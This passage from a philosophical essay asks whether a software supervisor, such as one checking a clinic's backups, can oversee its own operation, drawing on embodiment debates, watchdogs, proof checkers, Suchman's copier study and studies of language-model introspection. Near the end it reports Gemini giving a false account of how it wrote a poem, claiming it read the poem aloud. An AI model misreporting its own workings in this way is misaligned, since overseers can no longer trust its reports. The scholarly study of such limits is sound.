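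In *20 years after the embodied mind*, Müller (2013) concluded that books like *The Embodied Mind* had made computationalists change their position but had not refuted computationalism. Some computationalists now say that only conscious decisions follow the sequence of sensing, planning and then acting. Others admit that a program's symbols mean nothing at first and try to give them meaning by using robots. Müller also distinguished three claims that people often conflate when arguing about embodiment.

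- An *empirical* claim: in humans and other natural thinkers, thought, feeling and bodily processes are inseparable.
- An *engineering* claim: a well-designed body can save a robot a lot of computing. Some machines walk down a gentle slope without motors, because of how their legs swing. Even a dead trout can hold its place in a stream for a while, because of how its body interacts with the eddies.
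- A *conceptual* claim: thinking requires a body.

Müller accepts the first two and thinks the third is probably false, unless thinking requires grounded symbols. Only the third would support premise (2), and no amount of evidence for the other two would establish it. Müller may be too confident even about the empirical claim, because one of the examples, the effect of an object's handle on reaction times, later proved to be very small.

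### Turning a sphere inside out

*Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction* (Wolfendale, 2021) gives a reason to reject the conceptual claim by distinguishing what *enables* a kind of thinking from what *constrains* it. For example, children may learn to count on their fingers, but this doesn't limit arithmetic to numbers up to ten.

Wolfendale's main example comes from geometry. Stephen Smale proved that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing if its surface can pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and at the time nobody could picture how an imaginary sphere would do it either. Several mathematicians, including Bernard Morin, who was blind, eventually found a way by working together. They were all thinking about the same sphere, though Morin couldn't see and none of them could hold it. Wolfendale sees no good reason why humans, aliens and AI systems couldn't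 collaborate in the same way.

This is a good argument against the idea that people can think only about what their bodies let them see or do, but a weaker argument that a thinker could start out with no body at all. Morin presumably learned about shapes by touching things, and a defender of premise (2) can say that only beings who begin this way ever come to think about imaginary spheres. Given Wolfendale's distinction, the defender still has to support that claim, because humans may not have learned geometry in the only way possible.

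Mathematics is also the easiest case for Wolfendale. It is less obvious that someone could understand tennis or chairs without a body that can play tennis and sit.

### Madeleine and the talking lion

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Embedded or embodied?* (1996), accused Dreyfus of attributing to every member of a group what is true of the group as a whole. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), he applied this criticism to language. He argued that the concepts in a language depend on the bodies of the people who speak it, but that an individual can learn the language without having such a body.

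Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Dreyfus attributed this to the lion's body, arguing that a lion wouldn't share our concept of a chair because its legs are the wrong shape for sitting on one. Collins replied that the reason was social. If a cub capable of conversation grew up among people, it would learn to talk about chairs as they do, whatever the shape of its legs.

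Collins could cite himself as evidence. He spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, without doing any of the physics. He could pass as one of them in *imitation games*, where a judge asks questions and tries to tell the expert from the pretender. He calls this ability to understand a practice through its language *interactional expertise*. He thinks it is common and that large projects would fail without it. The physicists themselves need it, because each can do only one or two of the specialised jobs in their field but has to understand the others well enough to collaborate.

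The AI researcher Doug Lenat had used a more extreme case against Dreyfus. Oliver Sacks's patient Madeleine could neither see nor use her hands, but she spoke fluently, having learned from the people who looked after her. Lenat argued, and Collins at first agreed, that if she could become intelligent without a normally working body, so could a computer.

His critics thought this overlooked how much body Madeleine still had. Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins debated the point in *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (2007). Selinger challenged Collins to explain how something with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins admitted he had shown less than he thought, but said the body Selinger's argument required was "vestigial". He thought it would be more useful to find out how the ability to join a community declines as the body is reduced. Dreyfus thought both had a point, but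 that Collins still missed the importance of bodily engagement for *full* understanding.

Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, concedes more because of cats and dogs. Many of them grow up surrounded by human conversation, but none has ever learned to speak. Learning a language therefore takes a suitable brain as well as immersion, and human brains evolved together with human bodies. Collins now distinguishes three things that "the body" could mean. Madeleine's *individual body* could do very little, but she had the right *species body*, meaning that she belonged to a species whose typical body had led to a brain that can learn language. She also had a *generalised body*, with senses such as touch and an awareness of up and down. A computer has neither a species body of this kind nor a generalised body.

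Collins leaves open whether engineers could build the right sort of brain without growing it in a body, so he does not conclude that a computer could never learn a language as people do. He complains that defenders of the generalised body have never said how many senses a being could lose before it no longer had such a body. Some of them might also deny that a computer's sensors could ever count as senses.

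Bodies in the species sense are a cause of Madeleine's fluency, and a different cause might have the same effect. Evolution gave her a brain that can learn a language, and engineers might give a machine something that works as well. Language models suggest that they already have, at least for written language. This casts some doubt on a prediction in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* (Collins, 2008). It predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test, in which it must be taken for a person in conversation, unless someone found a way to embed it in social life. The University of Minnesota's *Can minds be disembodied?* (2026), which announces a talk by the philosopher Hong Yu Wong, states that language models have "arguably passed the Turing Test". Either reading what a community writes can partly replace living in it, or the tests have not been demanding enough.

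Collins would probably stress that language models haven't heard experts talk to each other. He thinks people become fluent in a practice through *spoken* conversation, and experts don't write down everything they tell each other. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how language models gather data with how people build scientific knowledge. One of its cases is a study of how physicists chose to ignore a fringe paper about gravitational waves. A model that had read the paper, but had never heard physicists talk about its author, might well give it too much weight. Access to those conversations would help the model more than a body would.

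Madeleine's case therefore counts against requiring an individual to have a body much like other people's, but not against requiring some body, since she had one.

### Having hardware and having a body

The Minnesota announcement raises the question of whether being physically realised is enough to count as being embodied. Materialists usually hold that something physical must realise every mind. If physical realisation is enough for embodiment, every running program has a body, and premise (3), the claim that a purely computational supervisor has no body of the required kind, is false.

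In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that software has no behaviour apart from the hardware that interprets it. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind controls the body through a gland in the brain. Bennett thinks AI researchers repeat this mistake, with software as the mind and hardware as the body, and calls their version *computational dualism*.

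Suppose a program consists only of the digit 1 and controls a robot standing with its back to a cliff. One interpreter turns every 1 into a step forwards, and another turns every 1 into a step backwards. The question of whether the program is safe has no answer until someone specifies the interpreter. Bennett writes this as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the program, f₂ is the interpreter and f₃ is the world in which the result takes effect.

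Bennett's own example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that favours the simplest explanation of what it has observed, and that theorists once thought was as intelligent as an agent could be. The simplicity of an explanation is measured by the length of the shortest program that expresses it, which depends on the machine that runs the program. If the agent only predicts a sequence, the choice of machine matters little, because changing it changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. But if the agent also acts, the choice can ruin its performance. For example, an agent that wrongly expects disaster from opening a door may never open it, and so never learn that it was wrong.

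Bennett concludes from this that software is "nothing more than the configuration of hardware", and proposes a theory in which a mind is part of its environment. On this theory, the distinctions a system's hardware can make limit what it can learn. For example, a refrigerator alarm that can register only whether the temperature is above 8 degrees cannot learn a rule about 5 degrees, however clever its software.

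Bennett's point about AIXI is sound, but it gives little support to the objection to software. It implies that we should ask what a program knows only when it is running on a particular machine with particular inputs. The clinic's checker already runs this way. A program's behaviour also depends on what the interpreter does, not on what it is made of. Two computers with different chips will give the same result if both follow the rules of the programming language.

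The claim that software is only a configuration of hardware is also doubtful. Müller describes an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes "and". If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is "true" whenever at least one input is. So one piece of hardware can carry out two computations, depending on how people use it. Bennett could answer that the gate behaves identically in both cases and only the labels differ.

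The objector can't count hardware as a body, because a purely computational supervisor has hardware by definition, and the objector claims that it still lacks something.

### Degrees of embodiment

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Body*, Susser (2013) tries to identify what is missing without requiring anything human. Susser accepts Dreyfus's view that intelligence needs a body and asks what human bodies have in common with those of dogs and octopuses. Susser takes the answer from the theorist Mark Bickhard, who compared three physical systems that each last only as long as matter or energy flows through them.

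- A chemical bath keeps reacting only while someone pumps in fresh chemicals.
- A candle flame helps to keep itself going.
- A bacterium can also change its methods. It swims while the sugar is getting more concentrated and tumbles when it is not.

Susser proposes that a body is a system that, like the bacterium, helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence by interacting skilfully with its surroundings. Attaching robot arms and legs to an ordinary computer wouldn't give it a body in this sense, because the computer doesn't need to use them to keep existing. This definition is less demanding than autopoiesis, which requires a system to make its own parts.

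Wolfendale distinguishes three other things that a human body provides, calling them incarnation, interaction and immersion. Together with Susser's proposal, they give four grades of embodiment.

- *Realisation* (Wolfendale's incarnation): something physical carries out the process.
- *Interaction*: what the system does affects what it senses next, and the other way round.
- *Immersion*: the system has a direct practical grip on its surroundings. An experienced driver can feel whether the car will fit through a gap, without thinking in centimetres.
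- *Self-maintenance*: what the system does helps to keep it in existence.

The table applies these grades to some hard cases, with the clinic's checker for comparison.

| | Realised | Interacting | Immersed | Self-maintaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's checker | yes | barely | no | no |
| Brain in a vat | yes | with a simulated world | yes | partly |
| Robot run by a remote program | yes | yes | possibly | usually not |
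| Avatar in a simulated world | yes | with a simulated world | possibly | only in the simulation |
| Data centre with sensors and cooling | yes | yes | hardly | partly |
| Software agent with tools | yes | with files and programs | possibly | usually not |

Suppose surgeons move someone's brain into a vat overnight, where a computer sends it the signals that a body would have sent and responds to its commands. In the morning this person would surely still know that 7 is a prime number. If premise (2) requires arms and legs, it implies that the person doesn't know this. A defender of the premise can say that the vat and the computer now serve as the brain's body, but then a machine can serve as a body. Or the defender can say that the brain is enough because it is alive, but then being alive matters rather than perceiving or acting.

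Wolfendale thinks that a human brain could control an android from far away without losing anything that a body makes possible, and a program on a distant server could be connected to the robot in the same way. But that connection can fail, and it would be strange if the program stopped knowing the layout of a building whenever someone unplugged a cable, and knew it again when they plugged the cable back in. A defender of the view that knowing requires a body could say that a knower needs only to have *had* one, as a paralysed person has. In that case a program could be permanently disconnected from the robot and remain a knower.

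An avatar is a figure in a simulated world, and the program that controls it can learn its way around. Wolfendale thinks an avatar could be a *lived body*, a body as its owner experiences it and acts through it. Even in people, the lived body differs from the biological one. Nobody feels their spleen as a separate thing they can act with, while a good pool player feels the cue strike the ball at the cue's tip. If the program concludes that a door in a simulated house is locked, a fact about the simulation makes that conclusion right or wrong, even though an opponent will say that nothing real happens to an avatar.

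In the data centre, sensors measure the heat, and a program speeds up the fans or moves work to cooler machines. If it did this badly enough, the computers would shut down and the program would stop running. This closely resembles Bickhard's bacterium, in which the state of one part reflects outside conditions and another part responds in a way that keeps the bacterium alive. One difference is that the computers would survive being switched off. Susser could also object that engineers added the cooling to a machine built for other purposes. But Susser's definition concerns what a system does, and it doesn't clearly exclude the data centre.

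Few people would say that the data centre knows things because it can cool itself. Adams and Aizawa make a similar point about garage-door openers, many of which shine a beam of light across the entrance and raise the door again if something breaks the beam. These openers sense and act, but Adams and Aizawa see no reason to call that thinking. So even if interaction is necessary for knowing, it is far from sufficient.

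The software agent is the case closest to the supervisor in premise (3). It might be a language model that edits a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. It has no camera or limbs, but what it does changes what it receives next. Anyone who denies that this is interaction has to explain why changing a file doesn't count as acting on the world, when a bad change can stop a clinic from finding its patients' records. The agent may even have some immersion, since it doesn't look up a rule for each edit. The claim that it maintains itself is much harder to defend, because it usually carries on just as well after a bad edit as after a good one.

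### Loose and strict bodies

Defenders of the objection can choose how much to put into the word "body", but each choice causes trouble for one of their premises.

They could require only interaction. This requirement makes premise (2) fairly plausible, because it includes rabbits, Madeleine and the brain in the vat, and excludes library books. But premise (3) is then no longer true of all software. The agent with tools and the program that cools its own data centre arguably both have bodies in this sense. An engineer could also exempt the clinic's checker from the argument by connecting it to a camera and a motor, without making it any better at finding corrupted records.

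A strict notion of a body avoids this result. If only living bodies count, premise (3) is true of every program now running, including programs that control robots. But premise (2) then means that only living things can know, and most of the evidence about the body doesn't support that. Engines and governors are coupled without being alive, and fitting a method to the distance between two ears doesn't require life either. Dreyfus's demand for a body like ours is strict in a different way, and it excludes the rabbits he himself discusses.

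So the strict version needs a separate argument that life is what matters. The enactivists have one, but it doesn't explain why only something that can die could be wrong about a sum. Susser's idea of a self-maintaining body might be a compromise, and Susser expects truly intelligent artificial systems to be hard to tell apart from living ones. But that idea allows for artificial knowers, and the data centre may already qualify. Without a better argument about life, premises (2) and (3) are each plausible on some reading of "body", but not on the same one.

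## Whether overseeing an operation requires understanding it

If a single meaning of "body" made premises (2) and (3) both true, it would follow that a supervising program is not a knowing subject. To conclude that the program also supervises badly, the argument would still need premise (4), that overseeing an operation requires knowing it.

"Overseeing" covers tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. *Monitoring* is registering an operation's state, *evaluation* is judging that state against a standard, and *understanding* is grasping why the state occurs and whether the standard fits. A nurse who reads 9 degrees on the vaccine refrigerator's thermometer is monitoring, and one who notes that 9 is above the limit of 8 is evaluating. A nurse who understands the refrigerator can also work out that somebody left the door open during a delivery, and that a limit of 8 is too high for a vaccine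 that arrived today.

### Governors, timers and proof checkers

Watt's governor monitors a steam engine in a very limited sense. At a steady speed, its weights hang about h = g/ω² below the pivot of their arms, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω the angular speed. At one turn per second, h is 25 centimetres. If the engine runs 10% faster, the weights rise by about 4 centimetres and partly close the steam valve.

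The governor doesn't hold the speed quite steady, however. A heavier load requires more steam, so the valve has to stay further open and the weights have to hang lower, which happens only if the engine turns more slowly. With a simple governor, the engine therefore settles a little below the speed the engineer wanted. No part of the governor registers this difference as an error, though the engineer can see it as one.

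In 1998 the philosopher William Bechtel argued, against van Gelder, that the governor does contain representations. The blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), whose writer had earlier praised van Gelder's argument, admits that Bechtel may be partly right. The dispute matters little for premise (4), because neither side thinks the governor knows anything.

A *watchdog timer* does a similar job for computers. It counts down from, say, two seconds and restarts the computer if it reaches zero. The main program has to keep resetting the count, which a frozen program can't do. The timer catches freezes without any information about what the program is doing. Because it lacks that information, it misses a program that keeps resetting the count while writing nonsense to the disk.

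A *proof checker* is about as strict as any evaluator can be. In the widely used checker Lean, a mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. But Lean can't check whether the formal theorem expresses what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that the clinic's backup program keeps its records safe, and formalises this as "when the program has finished, every file on the first computer has an identical copy on the second". Lean would correctly accept a proof of this statement for a program that erased both computers, because the first computer would have no files left without a copy.

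Proving a program correct also doesn't guarantee that the hardware will work, so a backup program that has been proved correct can still write to a failing disk. Primiero, in *Algorithmic iteration for computational intelligence*, treats a correct program as a mathematical object and notes that running it on particular hardware involves properties that formal correctness doesn't cover.

### A perfect copy of damaged files

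Suppose the clinic replaces its old checker with a much better supervisor. On Sunday, while the clinic is closed, a faulty update scrambles 3,900 of its 4,000 files. That night, the backup program copies all 4,000 to the second computer, replacing the previous night's good copies. The supervisor confirms that every file has a copy. It also calculates a *checksum* for each file and each copy, which is a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. Each file's checksum matches its copy's, so the supervisor prints "all correct".

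The monitoring and evaluation were accurate, because each copy is identical to its original, but the standard was flawed. Someone who understands that a clinic copies its records so it can recover them after an accident will see that an exact copy of a scrambled file is useless.

Once someone has seen this, they can turn it into another check. If staff normally change about 40 files a day, the supervisor could compare the new files with the previous night's copies and refuse to replace anything when more than 400 have changed. With this check, the supervisor would have stopped on Monday morning and saved the good copies. It would still only be evaluating, though against a better standard. An engineer had to understand what backups are for to choose the check, but the supervisor can apply it without that understanding.

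A defender of premise (4) can answer that it is then the engineer who oversees the backups, using the supervisor as a tool. This is a natural way to describe a check that someone designed for a fault they had foreseen, but faults that nobody foresaw are harder cases.

### Where adding checks can stop

The new check will fail too. A fault that changes one digit of a dose in 30 files a day never reaches the limit of 400. When the clinic moves to a new file format, all 4,000 files change for a good reason, and the supervisor blocks a sound backup. The engineer could make an exception for planned changes, but the faulty update was itself a planned change. Each exception needs another rule for when it applies, as in Dreyfus's regress of frames.

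Engineers often respond by adding layers. Sloman (2008) argues in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* that it is often simpler to add a second mechanism that monitors the first and changes what it does than to design one that handles every circumstance. A fast alarm, like the limit of 400, will sometimes go off wrongly or fail to go off when it should, so a further mechanism can decide when the alarm may interrupt. Sloman thinks layers could be added indefinitely in principle but not in practice.

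The layers can also watch one another instead of forming a tower. Catriona Kennedy, who worked with Sloman, built an intruder-detection system in which several monitors watch the main program and one another. Each can repair a damaged monitor by restoring its original code, so an intruder has to disable all of them at once. This removes the need for a final monitor that nothing watches. But the system still relies on the stored original code being sound, and the clinic's supervisor went wrong by relying on the same assumption.

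The regress is fatal only if a supervisor has to catch every possible fault. The clinic just needs the remaining risk to be small enough, and some checks reduce that risk even if nobody has listed the causes of damage in advance. Suppose the supervisor opens 300 randomly chosen files each night. If 1% of all the files are scrambled, the chance that the sample contains no scrambled files is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the chance of this happening two nights in a row is about 1 in 400. If the clinic also keeps a month of old copies, finding the damage a few days late does little harm.

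Sampling catches only damage that the supervisor can recognise. Unlike a scrambled file, a file with the wrong dose opens normally. As with the thermometer that had drifted, catching the error requires a second source, such as the pharmacy's records, even for an engineer who reads every file.

### What no program can verify

There are mathematical limits on what programs can verify, and they have nothing to do with whether a system has a body. People sometimes confuse these limits with the embodied objection.

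In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about formal systems that contain enough arithmetic and have axioms a program could list. If such a system is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statements, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. People trust the proof assistant Lean for other reasons, such as its core being small enough for others to inspect.

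Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof is short.

1. Suppose there were a program H that always gave the right answer.
2. Someone could then write a program D, which takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text. If H answers "stops", D runs forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
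3. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D stops, D runs forever, and if H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so there can be no such program.

Henry Rice later generalised the result. It follows that no supervisor can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it copies files faithfully. But this rules out only a method that works for every program. An engineer can prove that a program will stop if all it does is go through 4,000 files once. For harder programs, the engineer can ask whether the program has stopped within an hour instead of whether it will ever stop, and a watchdog timer can check this using only a clock.

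Giving H a robot's cameras and legs would not help, since nothing it could see or touch would reveal whether D stops. If some process in nature did reveal the answers, a program could read them through a cable. People, who have bodies, can't answer every such question either. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Christian Goldbach raised the underlying question in 1742, and for more than 250 years no mathematician could say whether the program would stop.

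Logicians have also studied self-knowledge more directly. In the system Primiero uses, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows that it knows it. These rules don't mention a body, but they are also little help to a supervisor, which first has to find out whether what it has registered is true. Sloman makes a related point that introspection is a kind of perception and can go wrong like any other. A voltmeter can misreport the voltage, though it can't be wrong about what voltage it reports. In the same way, the clinic's supervisor can be right that all its checks succeeded but wrong that the records are safe.

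### Whether the standards are the supervisor's own

Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and whether its criteria are its own, and both questions bear directly on supervision. The table gives their answers for several kinds of AI system.

| | Evaluates its own behaviour? | Criteria its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | no | no |
| Language models | no | no |
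| Symbolic planning | only whether preset conditions hold | no |
| Control systems | yes, by distance from a target now | no |
| Reinforcement learning | yes, including delayed effects | no |
| Systems with intrinsic motivation | yes | partly |

In supervised learning, people label examples, such as files marked "sound" or "scrambled," and a program learns to reproduce the labels. When it labels a new file, it can't check its answer until someone supplies the correct label. A planning program searches for steps that lead to a stated goal and checks only whether they reach it, not how close they come. A control system, such as a program that keeps a disk no more than 80% full, can measure at every moment how far it is from its target and whether it is getting closer.

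Reinforcement learning adds consequences over time, which Rafiee and Sutton regard as a significant advance. Suppose a program decides when to replace old backups and gets a reward of 1 if a test a week later restores the records. It has learned to predict a reward of 0.9 on an ordinary night. After it replaces 3,900 changed files, its prediction falls to 0.2. This drop of 0.7 counts against the decision days before anyone runs the test.

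The engineers still chose the reward. Some researchers try to make programs less dependent on that choice. They use *intrinsic motivation*, in which a program rewards itself for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings, or they let the program construct new goals from its experience. Rafiee and Sutton think that these methods make the standards less rigid, but that nobody has yet built a system whose standards come from its own organisation, as enactivists think a living thing's do.

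The contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning is less sharp than the table suggests. A reward, like a label, is an external signal. After training, a reinforcement learner can evaluate its position by the reward it expects, and a program trained on labels can output a probability for the label it assigns. The important difference is that a reinforcement learner's own actions produce its signals, so it learns the effects of its interventions.

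Rafiee and Sutton's claim that language models cannot evaluate their outputs without "outsourcing evaluation to external signals" is doubtful. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes a way to get an evaluation from the model alone, without labels, tests or human judgement. After a model has answered a question, the researchers show it the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is correct. They then compare the scores the model gives "True" and "False" as the next word. If d is the score for "True" minus the score for "False", the model's confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), so a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

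Rafiee and Sutton could say that such evaluations are worth little without an outside check. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) partly supports them. It finds that self-evaluation works best when general knowledge of language is enough, as in checking whether a text is consistent, but that models are often overconfident in wrong answers and underconfident in right ones. A model that uses its own scores to revise its work can therefore reinforce its mistakes. How well models judge themselves is an empirical question.

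Whether a model needs an outside signal also depends on the question. A model that has answered that 17 × 23 is 391 can check this by dividing 391 by 23, because the problem contains all the information it needs. It can't determine by reflection alone whether an update scrambled the clinic's files on Sunday. An engineer can't either, but that doesn't mean engineers can't evaluate backups. They can open a few files to check, and so can a language model that can run programs.

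The second question matters less for supervision than for autonomy. An auditor applies accounting rules that other people wrote, and the clinic wants its supervisor to apply the clinic's standards. To notice that a standard doesn't fit, the supervisor has to understand what the clinic wants from its backups, but it isn't obvious that the supervisor has to want anything for itself.

### Watching users through a keyhole

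A supervisor can also fail because it receives too little information about the operation. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied such a case in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985). The centre had a large photocopier with a computerised help system meant to guide people through complicated jobs. Suchman filmed people using it for the first time, often in pairs so that they would talk about what they were doing.

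The system first had users specify what kind of copies they wanted, then selected a plan to match. Working backwards from the plan's last step, it used the machine's sensors to check which requirements were met and displayed the instruction for the step still outstanding. This could work very well. When two users restarted a job with their document still on the glass, the system skipped the instructions they had already followed, as a helpful person would. But it had no record of what they had done. It skipped those instructions because the cover was closed, which the designers had assumed meant the users were ready to print.

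Suchman set out the recordings in four columns: what users did that the machine could not detect, what it could detect, what it displayed in response, and the designers' reasons. The machine could detect nothing the users said and only a few of their actions, such as closing a cover or choosing "Start", so it followed their behaviour, in Suchman's phrase, "through a key-hole".

One user wanted four copies of a document with several pages. The instructions were to load all the pages at once, but the user loaded only the first, and the machine made four copies of it. "So it made four of the first?" the user asked, and looked at the screen, which showed that the copies were ready. Taking this as confirmation, the user replaced the first page with the second. The sensors detected a document in the tray, and the system instructed the user to remove the originals. The user was waiting for copies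 of the second page, but the machine would not continue until that page was removed.

The opposite also happened. Two users who wanted five copies of a bound document thought something had gone wrong when they got a single copy. The machine had correctly made an unbound master copy first, from which it would make the five. The system could not correct their mistake, because its sensors showed no trouble.

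Suchman concedes in a footnote that designers could easily add a test for the first mistake, such as requiring more than one page in the tray. That test would get in the way of anyone with a one-page document. An observer learns users' intentions mainly from what they say. Suchman regards a test as a substitute for hearing this talk, and expects some versions of the problem to be easier to test for than others. The same is true of the checks on the clinic's backups.

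The copier study is good evidence that a supervisor needs access to the situation and some ability to make sense of it, but poor evidence that only a being with a body could have either. The copier already had sensors and moving parts, and a human expert in another room who received only the sensor readings would have missed the same mistakes. According to Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman later attributed the failure to the system's "limited access to what people were actually doing". Access alone would not have been enough, because even with a microphone, a program of 1985 could not have interpreted the question about "four of the first", though present language models probably could.

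People can also imagine understanding where there is none. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their problems. The counsellor's answers were random, but the students found coherent advice in them, and found reasons when two answers conflicted. The clinic's staff could easily make a similar mistake and take "all correct" to mean that their records are safe.

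### Breakdowns and promises

The computer scientist Terry Winograd and the former Chilean finance minister Fernando Flores made this kind of mistake a central theme of *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). Following Heidegger, they thought that people usually don't notice the equipment they are using until something interrupts them. They called such an interruption a *breakdown* and thought it valuable because it reveals what people had been relying on. At the clinic, the breakdown comes when a receptionist opens a patient's record on Monday and finds gibberish. No one asks what the backups contain until then. The supervisor had no breakdown because nothing interrupted it.

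Designers can anticipate some breakdowns and write checks for them, as the clinic's engineer did. Winograd and Flores argue that a problem exists only for someone with a background of concerns, and that a program has only the part of that background its designers spelled out. This described the programs of the 1980s well. A language model has absorbed a great deal of background that nobody spelled out, including many stories of backups that turned out to be useless. It may therefore recognise a problem that its developers never thought of, but that would not settle whether the problem is one for the model itself.

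Their other theme was commitment. An engineer who tells the staff that the backup is fine has made a kind of promise, so the staff are entitled to rely on the statement, ask for reasons and complain if it proves false. The supervisor can print the same words, but Winograd and Flores deny that it promises anything by doing so. *lessons from terry winograd* quotes their warning that people who interpret a machine as making commitments are "concealing the source of responsibility". Winograd and Flores hold that the commitment belongs to the people who produced the system.

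They also hoped that software could help people keep track of their promises to one another. Flores's company sold a program, the Coordinator, in which users marked their messages as requests, promises and so on. Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, objected that building such categories into software brings an agenda of discipline and control. Winograd (1994) replied that the aim had been to help people act, not to capture the whole of social life. Both sides assumed that the people, not the software, made the promises.

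Winograd still holds something like this view. Winograd's talk *What's up with AI* (2025) lists possible differences between people and computers, such as consciousness, understanding and autonomy, and singles out care. It also includes "abandoning responsibility" among the real problems that AI is already causing or soon will. An article in Communications of the ACM explicitly links care to responsibility, arguing that people show care by taking a stand and keeping to it over time, and that machines cannot do this.

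### Which kinds of oversight need a knowing subject

Premise (4) is false of monitoring and evaluation, since the governor, the timer and Lean do useful work at those levels without knowing anything. A defender can reply that these are only instruments and that their users do the overseeing. But if only a knower can count as overseeing, then premise (4) is true by definition, and "software cannot oversee its own operation" could be true even if the software caught every fault the clinic had.

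The premise is more plausible for understanding, which involves two different tasks. One is to work out whether a standard serves a purpose that someone already has. The clinic wants to be able to restore its records, so the supervisor should work out that matching checksums are not enough. A defender of the premise may say that a program that reaches this conclusion is only producing words. But if the program also devised new checks that kept catching kinds of damage nobody had described to it, the clinic would have what it wanted from an understanding supervisor, whether or not the program was a knowing subject in the demanding sense.

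The other task is to decide what the purpose should be. Suppose a patient asks the clinic to erase a record that the backups would preserve, and a doctor thinks the record may be needed later. A program could lay out the considerations and recommend an answer, but somebody has to decide what matters more to the clinic. The claim that oversight needs a being that cares about the outcome is most plausible here. But caring is not enough, because the clinic's director has the right to decide by virtue of their position, and a stranger who cared deeply about the patient would not have that right.

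Responsibility is a separate requirement from knowledge, because a person can have either without the other. The engineer who chose the checks is partly responsible for Monday's loss despite being asleep at the time. A visitor who sees on a screen that a record is scrambled knows about the damage but isn't responsible for it. So knowing things would not by itself make a program responsible, and a program's lack of responsibility doesn't show that it knows nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* separates three issues that people who raise the embodied objection tend to merge: who is responsible when the use of a computer causes harm, whether a computer could be responsible, and when people may responsibly hand a decision over to one.

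Someone might still try to connect responsibility with the body. According to *Can machines be people*, telling a serious moral claim from a joking one requires attention to cues such as tone of voice and facial expression. People may usually rely on these cues, but Bauby could have made a serious promise with one eyelid, and companies accept liability by letter. It seems to matter more that others can demand reasons, insist on repairs and impose a penalty that the responsible party minds. Present programs can give reasons and make some repairs, but it is doubtful that they mind anything.

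A person therefore has to be responsible for the supervisor. That person doesn't have to inspect every file, but they have to know what "all correct" covers. An engineer who knows only that the supervisor compares copies with originals is not entitled to tell the clinic that its records are safe.

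## How well present AI systems know and judge their own workings

If the clinic's supervisor is a language model, the person responsible for it can ask what "all correct" covers and how the model reached that verdict. The answer will probably sound sensible, but whether it is true depends on how well the model can report its own workings.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an example of a model badly misdescribing its own process. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Gemini replied that it had jotted down some words, pictured a savanna and "read the poem aloud several times", though it had no way of reading anything aloud. Comșa and Shanahan think Gemini was imitating the way human writers describe their work, because its training text contains many such descriptions.

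### When "introspection" is the right word

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. The elephant report fails this test, but they found another that passes it. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how strongly the model favours high-scoring words. If one word scores 2 points more than its only rival, the model picks it 88% of the time at temperature 1, 98% of the time at 0.5 and 73% of the time at 2.

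"Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?" describes a test in which Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" in search of "love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the answer through the sentence, so this counts as introspection under the paper's definition, which does not require consciousness.

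But anyone who read the two sentences could have made the same guess. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to someone who wakes up, looks at a thermometer someone else has used on them, and concludes that they have a fever. The paper reserves "introspection" for a process that reveals a system's internal states more reliably than any method available to an outsider that takes the same amount of computation. When Song and colleagues asked four models for "crazy" or factual sentences at various temperature settings, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models also judged their own temperature no better than they judged that of other models.

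Temperature is a hard test of self-knowledge because it takes effect only after the network has computed its scores, so the network can detect it only from the words already written. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested models on something the network does compute, the probability of a sentence. They took pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, measured which one a model was more likely to produce, and asked the model which was better. If models have special access to themselves, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random start. Across 21 open models, they found no such advantage. The models usually answered the grammar questions correctly, but apparently without using the probabilities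 that guide their writing.

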